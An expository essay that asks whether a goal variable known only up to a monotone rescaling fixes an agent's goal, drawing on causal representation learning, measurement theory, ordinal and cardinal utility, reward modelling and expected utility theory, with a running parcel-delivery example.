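# Ordinal and cardinal meaning of a goal variable known only up to a monotone rescaling

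## What it means to know a goal variable up to a monotone rescaling

A goal variable is a number that scores an agent's outcomes or steers its choices among them. It may measure something in the world that the agent cares about, such as how many parcels it delivers, or it may be the agent's utility, which represents how much the agent prefers each outcome. Outsiders can seldom observe a goal variable directly, so they have to infer it from what they can see. A family of statistical methods now does this for many kinds of hidden quantities, with proofs of how much the methods can recover. The proofs usually guarantee recovery only up to a monotone rescaling, an unknown transformation that can stretch and squeeze the scale and may also reverse it. The rescaled version shows which outcomes lie between which others, but not how far apart they are or which end of the scale is the high one.

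Whether a variable known only up to a monotone rescaling determines a goal depends on what a goal is. If a goal is only a ranking of outcomes, little is missing except which end of the ranking is better. Much more is missing if a goal also includes how much better one outcome is than another. A third position is that a number is not a goal until some rule turns it into choices. Judging between these positions requires knowing exactly what the recovery methods guarantee and which statements about a quantity are still meaningful when its scale is unknown.

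### How a method recovers a hidden variable

In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer a few causally related hidden variables from many low-level measurements. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) mentions single-cell biology, where the measurements come from individual cells and the hidden variables might be gene programs or clusters of proteins.

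Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, study the general problem of recovering hidden variables V₁, V₂ and so on from an observation X. The hidden variables influence one another through a causal model, and an unknown function f, the mixing function, turns their values into X = f(V). The function is smooth and loses no information, so it has an inverse, and the learner must find an encoder that takes X back to V.

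One dataset is not enough to recover the hidden variables up to a monotone rescaling, because very different encoders fit it equally well. The learner needs several datasets, each collected under an intervention, an outside change that alters how one hidden variable behaves and leaves the mixing function and the other causal mechanisms alone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that two different interventions on each hidden variable suffice, provided that each cuts the variable off from its usual causes and that some regularity conditions hold. The learner must know which two datasets come from interventions on the same variable, but need not know which variable it is.

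The main step of the proof compares two datasets that differ only in how V₁ is distributed. Dividing one probability density by the other cancels everything the datasets share and leaves a ratio r that depends only on V₁. The learner's variables, Z₁ and Z₂, must account for the same two datasets by changing the distribution of only one variable, say Z₁, so the learner's ratio depends only on Z₁. The two ratios must be equal for the same observation. One of the theorem's conditions makes r strictly monotone, so different values of V₁ always give different ratios. If V₁ varied with Z₂ while Z₁ stayed fixed, r would change but the learner's ratio would not. V₁ is therefore a function of Z₁ only. Applying the same reasoning to each pair of datasets separates all the hidden variables from one another.

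The learner gets the field's usual guarantee, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write as Zⱼ = ψⱼ(V_π(j)). Each recovered variable Zⱼ equals one true variable passed through an unknown invertible function ψⱼ. π is an unknown reordering, so the recovered variables have no labels, and somebody has to work out which of them is, say, the one about parcels. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) reaches the same guarantee under quite different assumptions.

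A learner cannot eliminate the rescaling because the mixing function is also unknown. Suppose the hidden variable is V, which is never negative, and the observations are X = f(V). A rival model with hidden variable W = √V and observations X = f(W²) predicts exactly the same data. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that further interventions do not help, because for every intervention on the true variables, an equally simple intervention on the rescaled ones yields the same data. A larger sample does not help either. Wu and colleagues point out that identifiability concerns what a learner could recover from infinite data, and that errors from finite and noisy samples are a separate problem.

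The size of the ambiguity depends on what the modeller assumes. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain this in terms of absorption, meaning that a transform of the hidden variables remains possible only if both the mixing function and the distribution of the hidden variables can change to compensate for it without leaving the class of models under consideration. Assuming linear relations among the hidden variables rules out a transform such as a square root. Under that assumption, *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) proves recovery up to order and multiplication by a constant. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) gets the same result for concepts in language models by assuming that concepts map linearly onto observations. The constant may still be negative,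 as *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) makes explicit for its own linear setting. In these results the spacing between values follows from the assumption of linearity, so the spacing is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

Weaker assumptions leave much more ambiguity. In general deep models with hidden variables, according to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), the ambiguity includes every smooth invertible map of the whole hidden space. Such a map can mix separate variables, such as parcels delivered and the weather. Li and colleagues describe an intermediate guarantee, often the more realistic one, under which a method separates groups of variables but may scramble the variables within each group. If a goal variable is in a scrambled group, even the ranking of its values is lost. The variable-by-variable guarantee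 is therefore a favourable case, and it is also the best that interventional data can give without assuming a particular functional form.

### Why the order survives, forwards or backwards

An invertible function of one number must send different inputs to different outputs, but it can still rearrange them in many ways. If the function is also continuous on an interval, it must be strictly monotone, meaning that it either always increases or always decreases. Suppose a continuous invertible function g did neither. Then there would be three inputs a < b < c for which g(b) is either above both g(a) and g(c) or below both. If it is above both, pick a value y below g(b) but above g(a) and g(c). A continuous function skips no intermediate value, so g equals y somewhere between a and b and again somewhere between b and c. Two different inputs then have the same output, which contradicts invertibility.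 If g(b) is below both, the same argument works with the inequalities reversed.

Some theorems explicitly guarantee recovery up to a monotone rescaling. For systems whose causal mechanisms change gradually, such as a car going through a turn, *TRACE* (Fan, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) guarantees that each recovered variable is a strictly monotonic function of one true variable.

The argument requires the true variable to range over an interval, in addition to requiring continuity. If the variable could take only the values 0, 4 and 9, an invertible function could swap 0 with 4 and leave 9 alone, which would change the ranking. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues avoids this by assuming that the hidden variables range over the whole real line. Such a theorem covers a quantity that comes in whole units only if we idealize it as a continuous amount that includes the whole numbers as particular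 points.

The argument allows the rescaling to be either increasing or decreasing, and the field's usual measure of success, the mean correlation coefficient, does not distinguish between the two. It pairs each recovered variable with a true one and averages the absolute values of their correlations. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers use rank correlation when the relations are nonlinear. Because the absolute value removes the sign, a recovered variable that reverses the true order exactly still gets a perfect score.

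### The parcel example

Suppose an agent can deliver 0, 4 or 9 parcels in a day. An observer who has only camera footage of the depot runs a recovery method on it and correctly identifies the recovered variable that tracks deliveries. The guarantee allows infinitely many versions of this variable, including the following.

| Version | 0 parcels | 4 parcels | 9 parcels | Step from 4 to 9, divided by step from 0 to 4 |
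|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 4 | 9 | 5/4 |
| Square root | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Negative | 0 | −4 | −9 | 5/4 |
| Negative root | 0 | −2 | −3 | 1/2 |

The square root keeps the direction and loses the spacing: the step from 4 to 9 parcels is the larger of the two on the true count and the smaller on the root. The negative does the opposite, keeping the relative spacing and losing the direction. The negative root loses both. (The square root is infinitely steep at zero, which a theorem about smooth maps would forbid, but a smooth increasing function can pass through the same three values.)

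In every row, the value for 4 parcels lies between the values for 0 and 9 parcels, and the guarantee preserves nothing else about three outcomes. The observer could equally have received the values 0, 1 and 1,000.

### Scales, and statements that survive them

Researchers studying measurement faced this problem long before it arose in machine learning. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement is. Their test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) responded by classifying scales according to how much their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

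Applying any increasing function to an ordinal scale preserves all the information in it. Mineral hardness is the classic example, since the numbers show only which minerals are harder than others. An interval scale can only be multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This is called a positive affine transform. Ratios of differences are meaningful on an interval scale, and "cardinal" refers to quantities with this much structure. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only its unit can be changed.

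Stevens used the same idea to decide which statistics suit which scale. The case at the median stays at the median under every increasing function, but the case at the mean stays at the mean only under linear ones. In the parcel example, the median outcome is 4 parcels in every row of the table. On the true count, the mean of 0, 4 and 9 is about 4.3, so 4 parcels is below average. On the square-root scale, the mean of 0, 2 and 3 is about 1.7, so 4 parcels, which has the value 2, is above average.

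Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, allowed ordinal scales to be transformed by decreasing functions as well as increasing ones, and attributed the practice of allowing only one kind to custom. Their definition of an ordinal scale exactly matches a recovered variable. Stevens's more common usage also requires the variable's direction to be known, which is the only requirement a recovered variable doesn't meet.

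Suppes and Zinnes also gave the general test, by which a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transform of the numbers in it. They illustrate it with temperature. If yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, the ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius it is 1.15. The statement that today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on the weather. But if the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on either scale.

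The test applies to whole statements, not to operations such as addition. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that the temperatures of two days add up to more than the temperature of a third, but meaningful to say that the mean for January exceeds the mean for February, even though computing a mean involves adding. Suppes and Zinnes allowed that their condition might be necessary but not sufficient, so a statement that passes may still lack content for some other reason.

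For the recovered parcel variable, the statement "4 parcels lies between 0 and 9" passes the test. "9 parcels ranks above 4" passes only for someone who has learned the direction from elsewhere. "The step from 4 to 9 is larger than the step from 0 to 4" fails even when the direction is known. The recovered variable therefore falls short of even a hyperordinal scale, a type that Suppes and Zinnes list between ordinal and interval scales. A hyperordinal scale determines which of two differences is larger, but not their ratio.

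### The same test in causal representation learning

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same test by asking what a recovered variable can be used for. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) calls a task identifiable if its output is the same for every model that fits the data equally well. A loosely identified model can therefore be good enough for one task and useless for another. Yao and colleagues give a version for causal questions, in which a recovered variable is causally valid for a given quantity if substituting it for the true variable leaves that quantity unchanged.

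The average treatment effect, which is the average change in an outcome when someone raises the treatment by one unit, cannot be determined from variables known only up to a rescaling. Suppose each extra courier on shift adds two parcels on average, so the true effect is 2. If the recovered outcome is half the parcel count, the analyst computes an effect of 1; if it is the negative of the count, −2. When the recovered treatment is α₁ times the true one and the recovered outcome is α₂ times the true one, the computed effect is the true effect multiplied by α₂/α₁, and the data put no limit on that factor. Yao and colleagues show this using only linear distortions. Under those, an analyst can still compare two observed treatments, because the unknown factor cancels from the ratio of their effects. If the recovered outcome is instead the square root of the true one, that comparison is also unreliable,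 because four extra parcels raise the square root by 2 when the count starts at 0 but by only about 0.8 when it starts at 4.

Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, does not change under an invertible relabelling, because the relabelling neither merges nor splits values. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a related result for the strength of a causal link, which they measure by how far cutting the link shifts the distribution of the variables. They concluded that a recovered model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention but does show how strongly one hidden variable influences another. An observer of the depot could thus learn that deliveries depend heavily on staffing, but not whether more staff means more parcels or fewer, or how many.

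A rescaled variable can also be adequate in one role and inadequate in another. Suppose the hidden variable W is a confounder, which influences both treatment and outcome, and the analyst observes the treatment and outcome directly. The standard remedy is to compare cases with the same value of W and average over the comparisons. Cases with the same value of W also have the same value of √W, so the comparison groups do not change and the estimate is still correct. Yao and colleagues tried this in a simulation with five variables. When they then added small amounts of two other hidden variables to a well-recovered confounder, the estimated effect became biased, even though the contaminated version still accounted for 94% of the variation in the true one.

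Not knowing the scale is a problem for a goal variable, as it is for a hidden outcome, because people want to know how much more one result achieves than another. Yao and colleagues argue that an analyst with a hidden outcome must either measure it directly or settle for a quantity that the transform does not change. In their test on real data, they measured the outcome directly, using videos of ants from an experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changes grooming. Human annotators defined the outcome by marking grooming in some of the footage, and classifiers trained on those marks labeled the rest.

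### Two readings of "goal variable"

So far we have assumed that the true variable has a scale that the observer doesn't know. This is right for a feature of the world, such as a number of parcels. Suppes and Zinnes classify counting as an absolute scale, meaning that neither the unit nor the zero can be chosen. Nine parcels is more than twice four parcels, regardless of what a method can extract from camera footage. The range of possible transforms then describes the observer's ignorance, which the observer could remove by counting the parcels at the depot.

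For utility, however, the unit and zero are arbitrary, so an observer who doesn't know them isn't missing any fact about the agent. Suppes and Zinnes class both cardinal utility and temperature as interval scales, and they remark that the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade is arbitrary because no meteorological experiment could single out one over the other. People disagree about whether the relative spacing between utilities is also arbitrary. Those who take utility to be cardinal, usually because of expected utility theory (which averages utilities weighted by their probabilities), think an observer who knows only the ranking lacks real information about the agent. Others think there is no such information to lack, because utility is only a ranking.

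Suppes and Zinnes stress that one cannot tell the scale type from the numbers alone, and that one has to know which facts the numbers are supposed to represent. The values 0, 2 and 3 could be a distorted record of 0, 4 and 9 parcels, or an undistorted record of the utilities of an agent for which each further parcel matters less than the one before. An agent can also care about the parcel count without caring in proportion to it, so an observer who recovered the count exactly, including its direction and spacing, would still have to find out whether the agent's utility rises or falls with the count, and along what curve.

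## The view that the ranking of outcomes is the whole goal

Ordinalism is the view that a goal is a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and that the numbers in a utility function only record the ranking. If that is right, an observer who has recovered an agent's utility up to a monotone rescaling knows everything about the goal except which end of the ranking is best. Economists developed the view in the first half of the twentieth century, and some machine learning researchers now defend a version of it for the scores that guide language models.

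### How economists gave up measuring utility

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as the amount of satisfaction a person gets from each good. Francis Edgeworth used these amounts to define indifference curves, each joining combinations of goods that a person likes equally well. In 1906 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto started instead from the curves, which he thought observers could establish from people's choices, and then assigned numbers to them. Any numbers would do as long as a preferred curve got a higher one. The result is like a map that shows the order of its contour lines but not their heights, which is enough to find the summit.

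In 1934 the British economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on this basis. They replaced marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good, with the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. Suppose x loaves and y apples together have utility xy. For someone with 2 loaves and 6 apples, the marginal utilities are 6 for loaves and 2 for apples, so the person would trade at a rate of 3 apples per loaf. If we use the square of xy, the marginal utilities become 144 and 48, but the rate is still 3. An increasing transform multiplies both marginal utilities by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio.

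Lionel Robbins, another British economist, had argued in 1932 that economists need to assume only that people can put their options in order. He added that no observation could show that one person gets more satisfaction than another. Ordinalists can therefore appeal to evidence as well as simplicity. If two utility functions lead to the same choice from every set of options, those choices can't be evidence for one function over the other, and the differences between the functions don't help explain the choices.

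Gérard Debreu gave the view its standard mathematical form in 1954. He proved that, on a wide class of outcome spaces that includes bundles of finitely many goods, a continuous utility function represents every preference that is complete, transitive and continuous. The function gives higher numbers to preferred outcomes and equal numbers to outcomes the agent likes equally. A preference is complete if the agent can compare any two outcomes. It is transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. It is continuous if an agent that prefers A to B also prefers any outcome close enough to A over any outcome close enough to B.

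That function is unique up to increasing transforms. Suppose u and v represent the same preference, and define h by h(u(x)) = v(x) for every outcome x. This definition is consistent because two outcomes with the same value of u are equally good, so they have the same value of v. The function h is increasing because an outcome with a higher value of u is better, so it has a higher value of v. Conversely, applying any increasing function to u gives another utility function for the same preference.

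With finitely many outcomes, a ranking needs no continuity condition to have a utility function, since we can score each outcome by the number of outcomes ranked below it. An agent that prefers more parcels would then give 0, 4 and 9 parcels the utilities 0, 1 and 2. With infinitely many outcomes, some rankings have no utility function. Suppose an agent cares first about the total weight it delivers and uses fuel saved only to break ties, where both quantities vary continuously. For each weight w, a utility function would need a gap between its value for w with no fuel saved and its value for w with some fuel saved. The gaps for different weights could not overlap, and each would contain a fraction. This is impossible because there are more possible weights than fractions. An ordinalist can accept this result, because the agent still has a definite ranking even though no utility function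 represents it.

### Why the best outcome stays the same

The main fact in favour of ordinalism is that a strictly increasing transform never changes which available outcomes are best. Let B be any set of available outcomes, u a utility function and h a strictly increasing function. If x is best in B under u, then u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in B. Since h is increasing, h(u(x)) ≥ h(u(y)), so x is still best. If x is not best, then some y in B has u(y) > u(x), so h(u(y)) > h(u(x)) and x is not best on the new scale either.

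An agent that prefers more parcels and can choose among 0, 4 and 9 will therefore choose 9 whether the parcels are measured by the true count, its square root, or the scale that assigns 0, 1 and 1,000. If 9 becomes impossible, it will choose 4 on all three scales. Once the observer knows whether the agent prefers more or fewer parcels, the ranking determines what the agent will do whenever it can pick an outcome directly.

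### Reward models that need only the right order

A reward model is a network that developers train on human judgments to score an AI system's outputs. Typically, people compare two responses to a prompt, and developers fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer the first response depends on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%, so fitting the model means getting the sizes of the differences right as well as the order of the rewards.

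Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that this is more than a reward model needs. They instead require order consistency, which means that the learned reward ranks any two responses in the same order as the true reward. Such a reward is an increasing transform of the true one. The transform may distort the predicted preference probabilities, but they argue that it does not affect the result of optimizing the responses. They therefore propose a simpler training method, in which an ordinary classifier predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison, and the classifier's raw score serves as the reward.

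Best-of-N selection is a case where order is enough. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This is a choice from a list of available outcomes, so the proof above applies. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, whatever the gaps between its scores.

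A ranking used to pick the best of many outcomes has to be accurate near the top. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of best-of-N depends on the scores only through their ranks, and mostly on the highest ranks when N is large. With 64 samples, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A reward model can therefore order most pairs correctly and still select badly. In one test, a reward model scored answers to math problems without seeing the questions. Selection worked best with 4 samples, and with 256 the share of correct answers was about 6 percentage points lower. Respacing the scores would not fix this, because the error is in their order.

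Gui and colleagues also use a quantity that an ordinalist cannot rescale freely. To decide how large N should be, they average the true quality of the selected responses, and an average depends on the spacing between values. In their tests on real responses, quality has only two values, correct and incorrect, so the average is the proportion correct. Two values have only one gap between them and no other gap to compare it with, so every increasing transform is also positive affine on those values. Ordinal and cardinal information are therefore the same for a goal that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, but they can differ when there is a third outcome, such as 4 parcels.

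### Why the size of a reward gap matters in penalized training

Developers more often use a reward model to train the language model itself than to choose among its finished responses. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, partly to preserve abilities that it already has. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the standard form. If π is the trained model's probability distribution over responses and π_ref is the original model's, training tries to maximize

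average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal distribution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof by rewriting the objective as β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique best choice. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as generalized Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

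In this formula the size of a reward gap matters. Take two responses that the original model is equally likely to give, and let β be 1. If their rewards differ by 1 under one reward model, the trained model gives the better one e times as often as the other, or about 2.7 times. If they differ by 2 under another reward model, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Both reward models rank the responses the same way, but training on them produces different behaviour. Further training does not remove this difference, because the optimal policies themselves differ.

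Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, since Z absorbs it. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* also points out that multiplying the rewards and β by the same positive factor does not change the optimum. These are the transforms that a cardinal scale allows, and β sets its unit. Sun and colleagues' claim therefore holds for best-of-N and other methods that pick the top-scoring option, but not for penalized training.

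An ordinalist can reply that a correct ranking still guarantees an improvement. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that if the learned reward preserves the order of the true reward, the optimum of penalized training has a higher average true reward than the original model. They assume that the original model gives every response some probability and that the responses are not all equally good. The result holds because the optimum multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with the learned reward, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones. The guarantee also holds under any increasing transform of the true reward, because a learned reward that preserves the order of one version preserves the order of every other.

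But the guarantee does not determine how large the improvement is. Suppose the responses are three delivery plans that yield 0, 4 and 9 parcels, and the original model chooses each a third of the time, for an average of 4.3 parcels. With β at 1, training on the true count raises the average to about 9.0, and training on its square root raises it to about 7.4. Training on the scores 0, 0.001 and 0.002, which keep the same order, raises it by only about 0.003.

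Another possible reply is that the penalty, rather than the goal, brings in the scale. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) supports this by comparing the usual penalty with one that measures the divergence in the other direction, from π_ref to π. Switching to that penalty changes the optimum in the same way as keeping the usual one and applying a particular increasing, convex function to the rewards. The probabilities below for the three plans, again with β at 1, show how much both choices matter.

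| Reward | Penalty | 0 parcels | 4 parcels | 9 parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | Usual | 0.01% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| Square root | Usual | 3.5% | 26.0% | 70.5% |
| True count | Other direction | 3.6% | 6.2% | 90.2% |

In each row, better plans are more probable. How much more probable they are depends on the reward's spacing and the penalty, so an ordinalist can say that the spacing is a training setting developers may adjust as they like, not part of what anyone wants. This seems right when the penalty is just a precaution. It is less convincing if someone truly cares about staying close to the original model, because then how much reward justifies a given departure is part of what that person wants.

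### Reward models with the same ranking can teach at different speeds

Spacing also affects how quickly a model learns. Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, which measures how much rewards vary across the responses a model is likely to give. When the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat around the starting point, which slows training. They proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, and this bound grows as the variance shrinks. The result holds regardless of the reward model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

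They then proved, for a simplified kind of model with one adjustable number per response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. Training can be slow when the reward model ranks the responses correctly but gives nearly the same score to every response the model is likely to produce. It can be fast even when the reward model gets nearly every comparison wrong, provided that one very good response scores much higher than the rest.

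Their experiments used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores of a strong existing reward model as the true reward. To get a reward model that was perfectly accurate but poor for training, they squeezed the true rewards together without changing their order. All the reward models produced scores on a common scale, so a difference in units could not explain the results. The squeezed version had a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly on the language model's own responses. Even so, training with the squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across the reward models, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's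 own responses.

During the first couple of passes, training on some of the inaccurate models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, although Razin and colleagues found that with longer training on an inaccurate reward, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. The inaccurate models had an early advantage because they were easier to learn from, not because they were closer to what the trainers wanted. An ordinalist can accept all of this without changing their view of goals. A teacher who marks every essay between 70 and 71 may have excellent judgment about which essays are better and still be of little help to a student. The experiments show that a ranking is not enough to build an efficient training signal. The penalized optimum is a more serious difficulty for ordinalism, since there the ranking determines neither the speed of training nor its end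 point.

### Quantiles as an ordinal rule for gambles

Penalized training produces a distribution over responses, which is a gamble, so the difficulty is one that ordinalists face whenever outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent can have 4 parcels for certain or take a 60% chance of 9 parcels and a 40% chance of 0. On the true count, the gamble averages 5.4 and the sure option is worth 4. On the square-root scale, the gamble averages 1.8 and the sure option is worth 2. An agent that maximizes the average therefore takes the gamble on the true count and refuses it on the square-root scale, even though both scales rank the three outcomes identically.

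One solution is to let the agent rank gambles directly. Any increasing transform of the numbers that record this ranking still preserves it. But a ranking of gambles contains more information than a ranking of outcomes, and under the conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem it is enough to give the outcomes cardinal utilities. Someone who thinks the ranking of outcomes is the whole goal instead needs a rule that compares gambles using only that ranking and the probabilities.

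The economist Charles Manski proposed in 1988 that such an agent could maximize a quantile. For a number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile of a gamble is the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome to the best, reach τ. The median is the case τ = 0.5. An increasing transform h changes neither the order of the outcomes nor their probabilities, so the same outcome remains the τ-quantile. In symbols, Q_τ(h(X)) = h(Q_τ(X)), where X is the uncertain value of the goal variable. If one gamble has a higher τ-quantile than another, it therefore still does after any increasing transform.

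In the parcel gamble, the outcome 0 has a probability of 40%, so the cumulative probability first reaches one half at 9 parcels. The median of the gamble is therefore 9 and the median of the sure option is 4, so an agent that maximizes the median takes the gamble. It makes the same choice on the true count, the square root, and every other increasing scale.

Christopher Chambers showed in 2009 that quantiles are essentially the only way to assign a value to each gamble that respects every increasing rescaling, never penalizes a shift of probability towards better outcomes, and meets a technical continuity condition. An ordinalist therefore has few alternatives to quantiles for valuing gambles. In 2010, Marzena Rostek derived quantile maximization from conditions on an agent's choices, much as others had done for expected utility.

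The rule avoids depending on scale by ignoring most of the gamble. An agent that maximizes the median would be no more willing to take a gamble with a 45% chance of winning if the better outcome were 9,000 parcels instead of 9. It would still accept a gamble with a 60% chance of winning if the worse outcome were a fire that destroyed the depot. Ordinalists might answer that saying how bad a fire is assumes the scale they reject. But the median also ignores facts that are purely about order. For example, one gamble might offer a 60% chance of 9 parcels and a 40% chance of 0, while another offers a 60% chance of 9 and a 40% chance of 4. The second gamble is better in its bad case and equal in its good case, but both medians are 9, so the rule treats the gambles as equally good.

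The median also responds oddly to changes in probability. Raising the chance of 9 parcels from 60% to 99% leaves it at 9, while lowering the chance from 51% to 49% drops it from 9 to 0.

The agent's choice also depends on τ. An agent that maximizes the 0.3-quantile values the gamble at 0 parcels, because the bad outcome has a probability of 40%, so it takes the sure 4. The same happens for every τ up to 0.4, and for every higher τ the agent gambles. Two agents with the same ranking of outcomes can thus make opposite choices because one is more cautious, and Rostek interprets τ as an attitude to risk. The ranking doesn't determine τ, so it doesn't determine what the agent will do. Quantile maximization does reduce what must be added to the ranking, from the shape of a whole utility curve to one number that doesn't depend on the scale.

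### Between a ranking and a full scale

A ranking contains more information about differences than people usually assume. Baccelli (2023) observes in *Ordinal utility differences* that if an agent ranks a above b and b above c, the step from c to a must be larger than the step from b to a, because the first step includes the second. For example, going from 0 to 9 parcels is a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 9 on every increasing scale. A ranking also settles any comparison between an improvement and a deterioration.

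Baccelli checked all 24 rankings of four distinct options a, b, c and d to see whether the ranking decides which is larger, the step from a to b or the step from c to d. It does in all but the third of cases where the two steps go in the same direction and either partly overlap or lie one after the other. With 0, 4, 6 and 9 parcels, for instance, the ranking alone shows that the step from 0 to 9 is larger than the step from 4 to 6. It does not settle the comparison of 0 to 6 with 4 to 9, which partly overlap, or of 0 to 4 with 6 to 9, which are separate.

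The two-thirds figure overstates how informative a ranking usually is in practice. In half of the 24 cases, one change is an improvement and the other a deterioration, so comparing them requires no theory. Among the 12 cases where both changes go the same way, the ranking determines the answer in only 4. It does not determine whether the step from 0 to 4 is larger than the step from 4 to 9, which is the comparison that separates the true count from its square root.

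Baccelli's more important result is that, given a sufficiently rich set of options, an ordinalist needs only one further assumption to get cardinal utility. This assumption is completeness, which means that any two differences can be compared. A ranking settles only some of these comparisons, but those it settles already obey the standard rules for comparing differences. For example, if the step from b to a is at least as large as the step from d to c, and the step from e to b is at least as large as the step from f to d, then the combined step from e to a is at least as large as the one from f to c. Ordinal and cardinal utility thus differ in how many comparisons of differences have an answer, and intermediate positions are possible.

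In 2006, Michael Mandler argued that economists can assume that utility is concave, meaning that each further unit of a good adds no more than the one before, without assuming a full cardinal scale. The assumption rules out many of the utility functions that fit a ranking but leaves many others. For example, it implies that the step from 4 to 9 parcels is at most 5/4 as large as the step from 0 to 4, because it covers five parcels rather than four. The true count, with a ratio of exactly 5/4, and the square root, with a ratio of 1/2, both meet this condition, but the scale that assigns 0, 1 and 1,000 fails it with a ratio of 999.

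Knowing that an agent maximizes expected utility and that its utility is concave is enough to rule out some gambles, but not to predict every choice. No such agent strictly prefers a gamble between 9 parcels and 0 to a sure 4 parcels when the chance of 9 is below 4/9, or about 44%. At 60%, the choice depends on the utility function. An agent whose utility is the true count prefers the gamble, while one whose utility is the square root of the count prefers the sure 4 parcels.

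An observer who has only a recovered variable cannot use this compromise directly, because concavity depends on the scale of the underlying quantity. Utility proportional to the parcel count is a straight line when plotted against the count, but curves upward when plotted against the count's square root. An observer must be able to count parcels to say that each further parcel matters less than the last.

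## The view that a goal also fixes strength of preference

Cardinalism is the view that a goal includes how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The main argument for it is that agents can seldom pick an outcome directly. A delivery agent picks a route, and traffic and weather help determine whether it delivers 0, 4 or 9 parcels, so its options are gambles. If its goal ranked the three outcomes but not the gambles, most of its decisions would remain open. A quantile rule would settle them, but it ignores most of the information about each gamble's possible outcomes and their probabilities. Cardinalists instead count the ranking of gambles as part of the goal. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if such a ranking meets four conditions, it also gives the outcomes a scale.

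### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) state the four conditions, or axioms, in modern form in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Debreu had already required two of them, completeness and transitivity, of preferences between outcomes. Here they apply to preferences between gambles.

The third axiom, independence, concerns mixtures. Suppose one coin gives the agent A on heads and C on tails, while another coin with the same bias gives it B on heads and C on tails. The agent must prefer the first coin exactly when it prefers A to B. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the coin that gives an apple on heads to the one that gives a banana, when both give chocolate on tails.

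The fourth axiom, continuity, requires that if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, then for some probability p, getting A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as getting B. An agent violates this axiom if it would never accept any risk of a depot fire, however small, to deliver 9 parcels instead of 4.

The theorem states that a ranking of gambles satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For a gamble that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

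p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The theorem also shows that u is unique up to positive affine transforms. Such a transform multiplies every utility by a positive number a and adds b, so each expected utility E becomes aE + b and the gambles stay in the same order.
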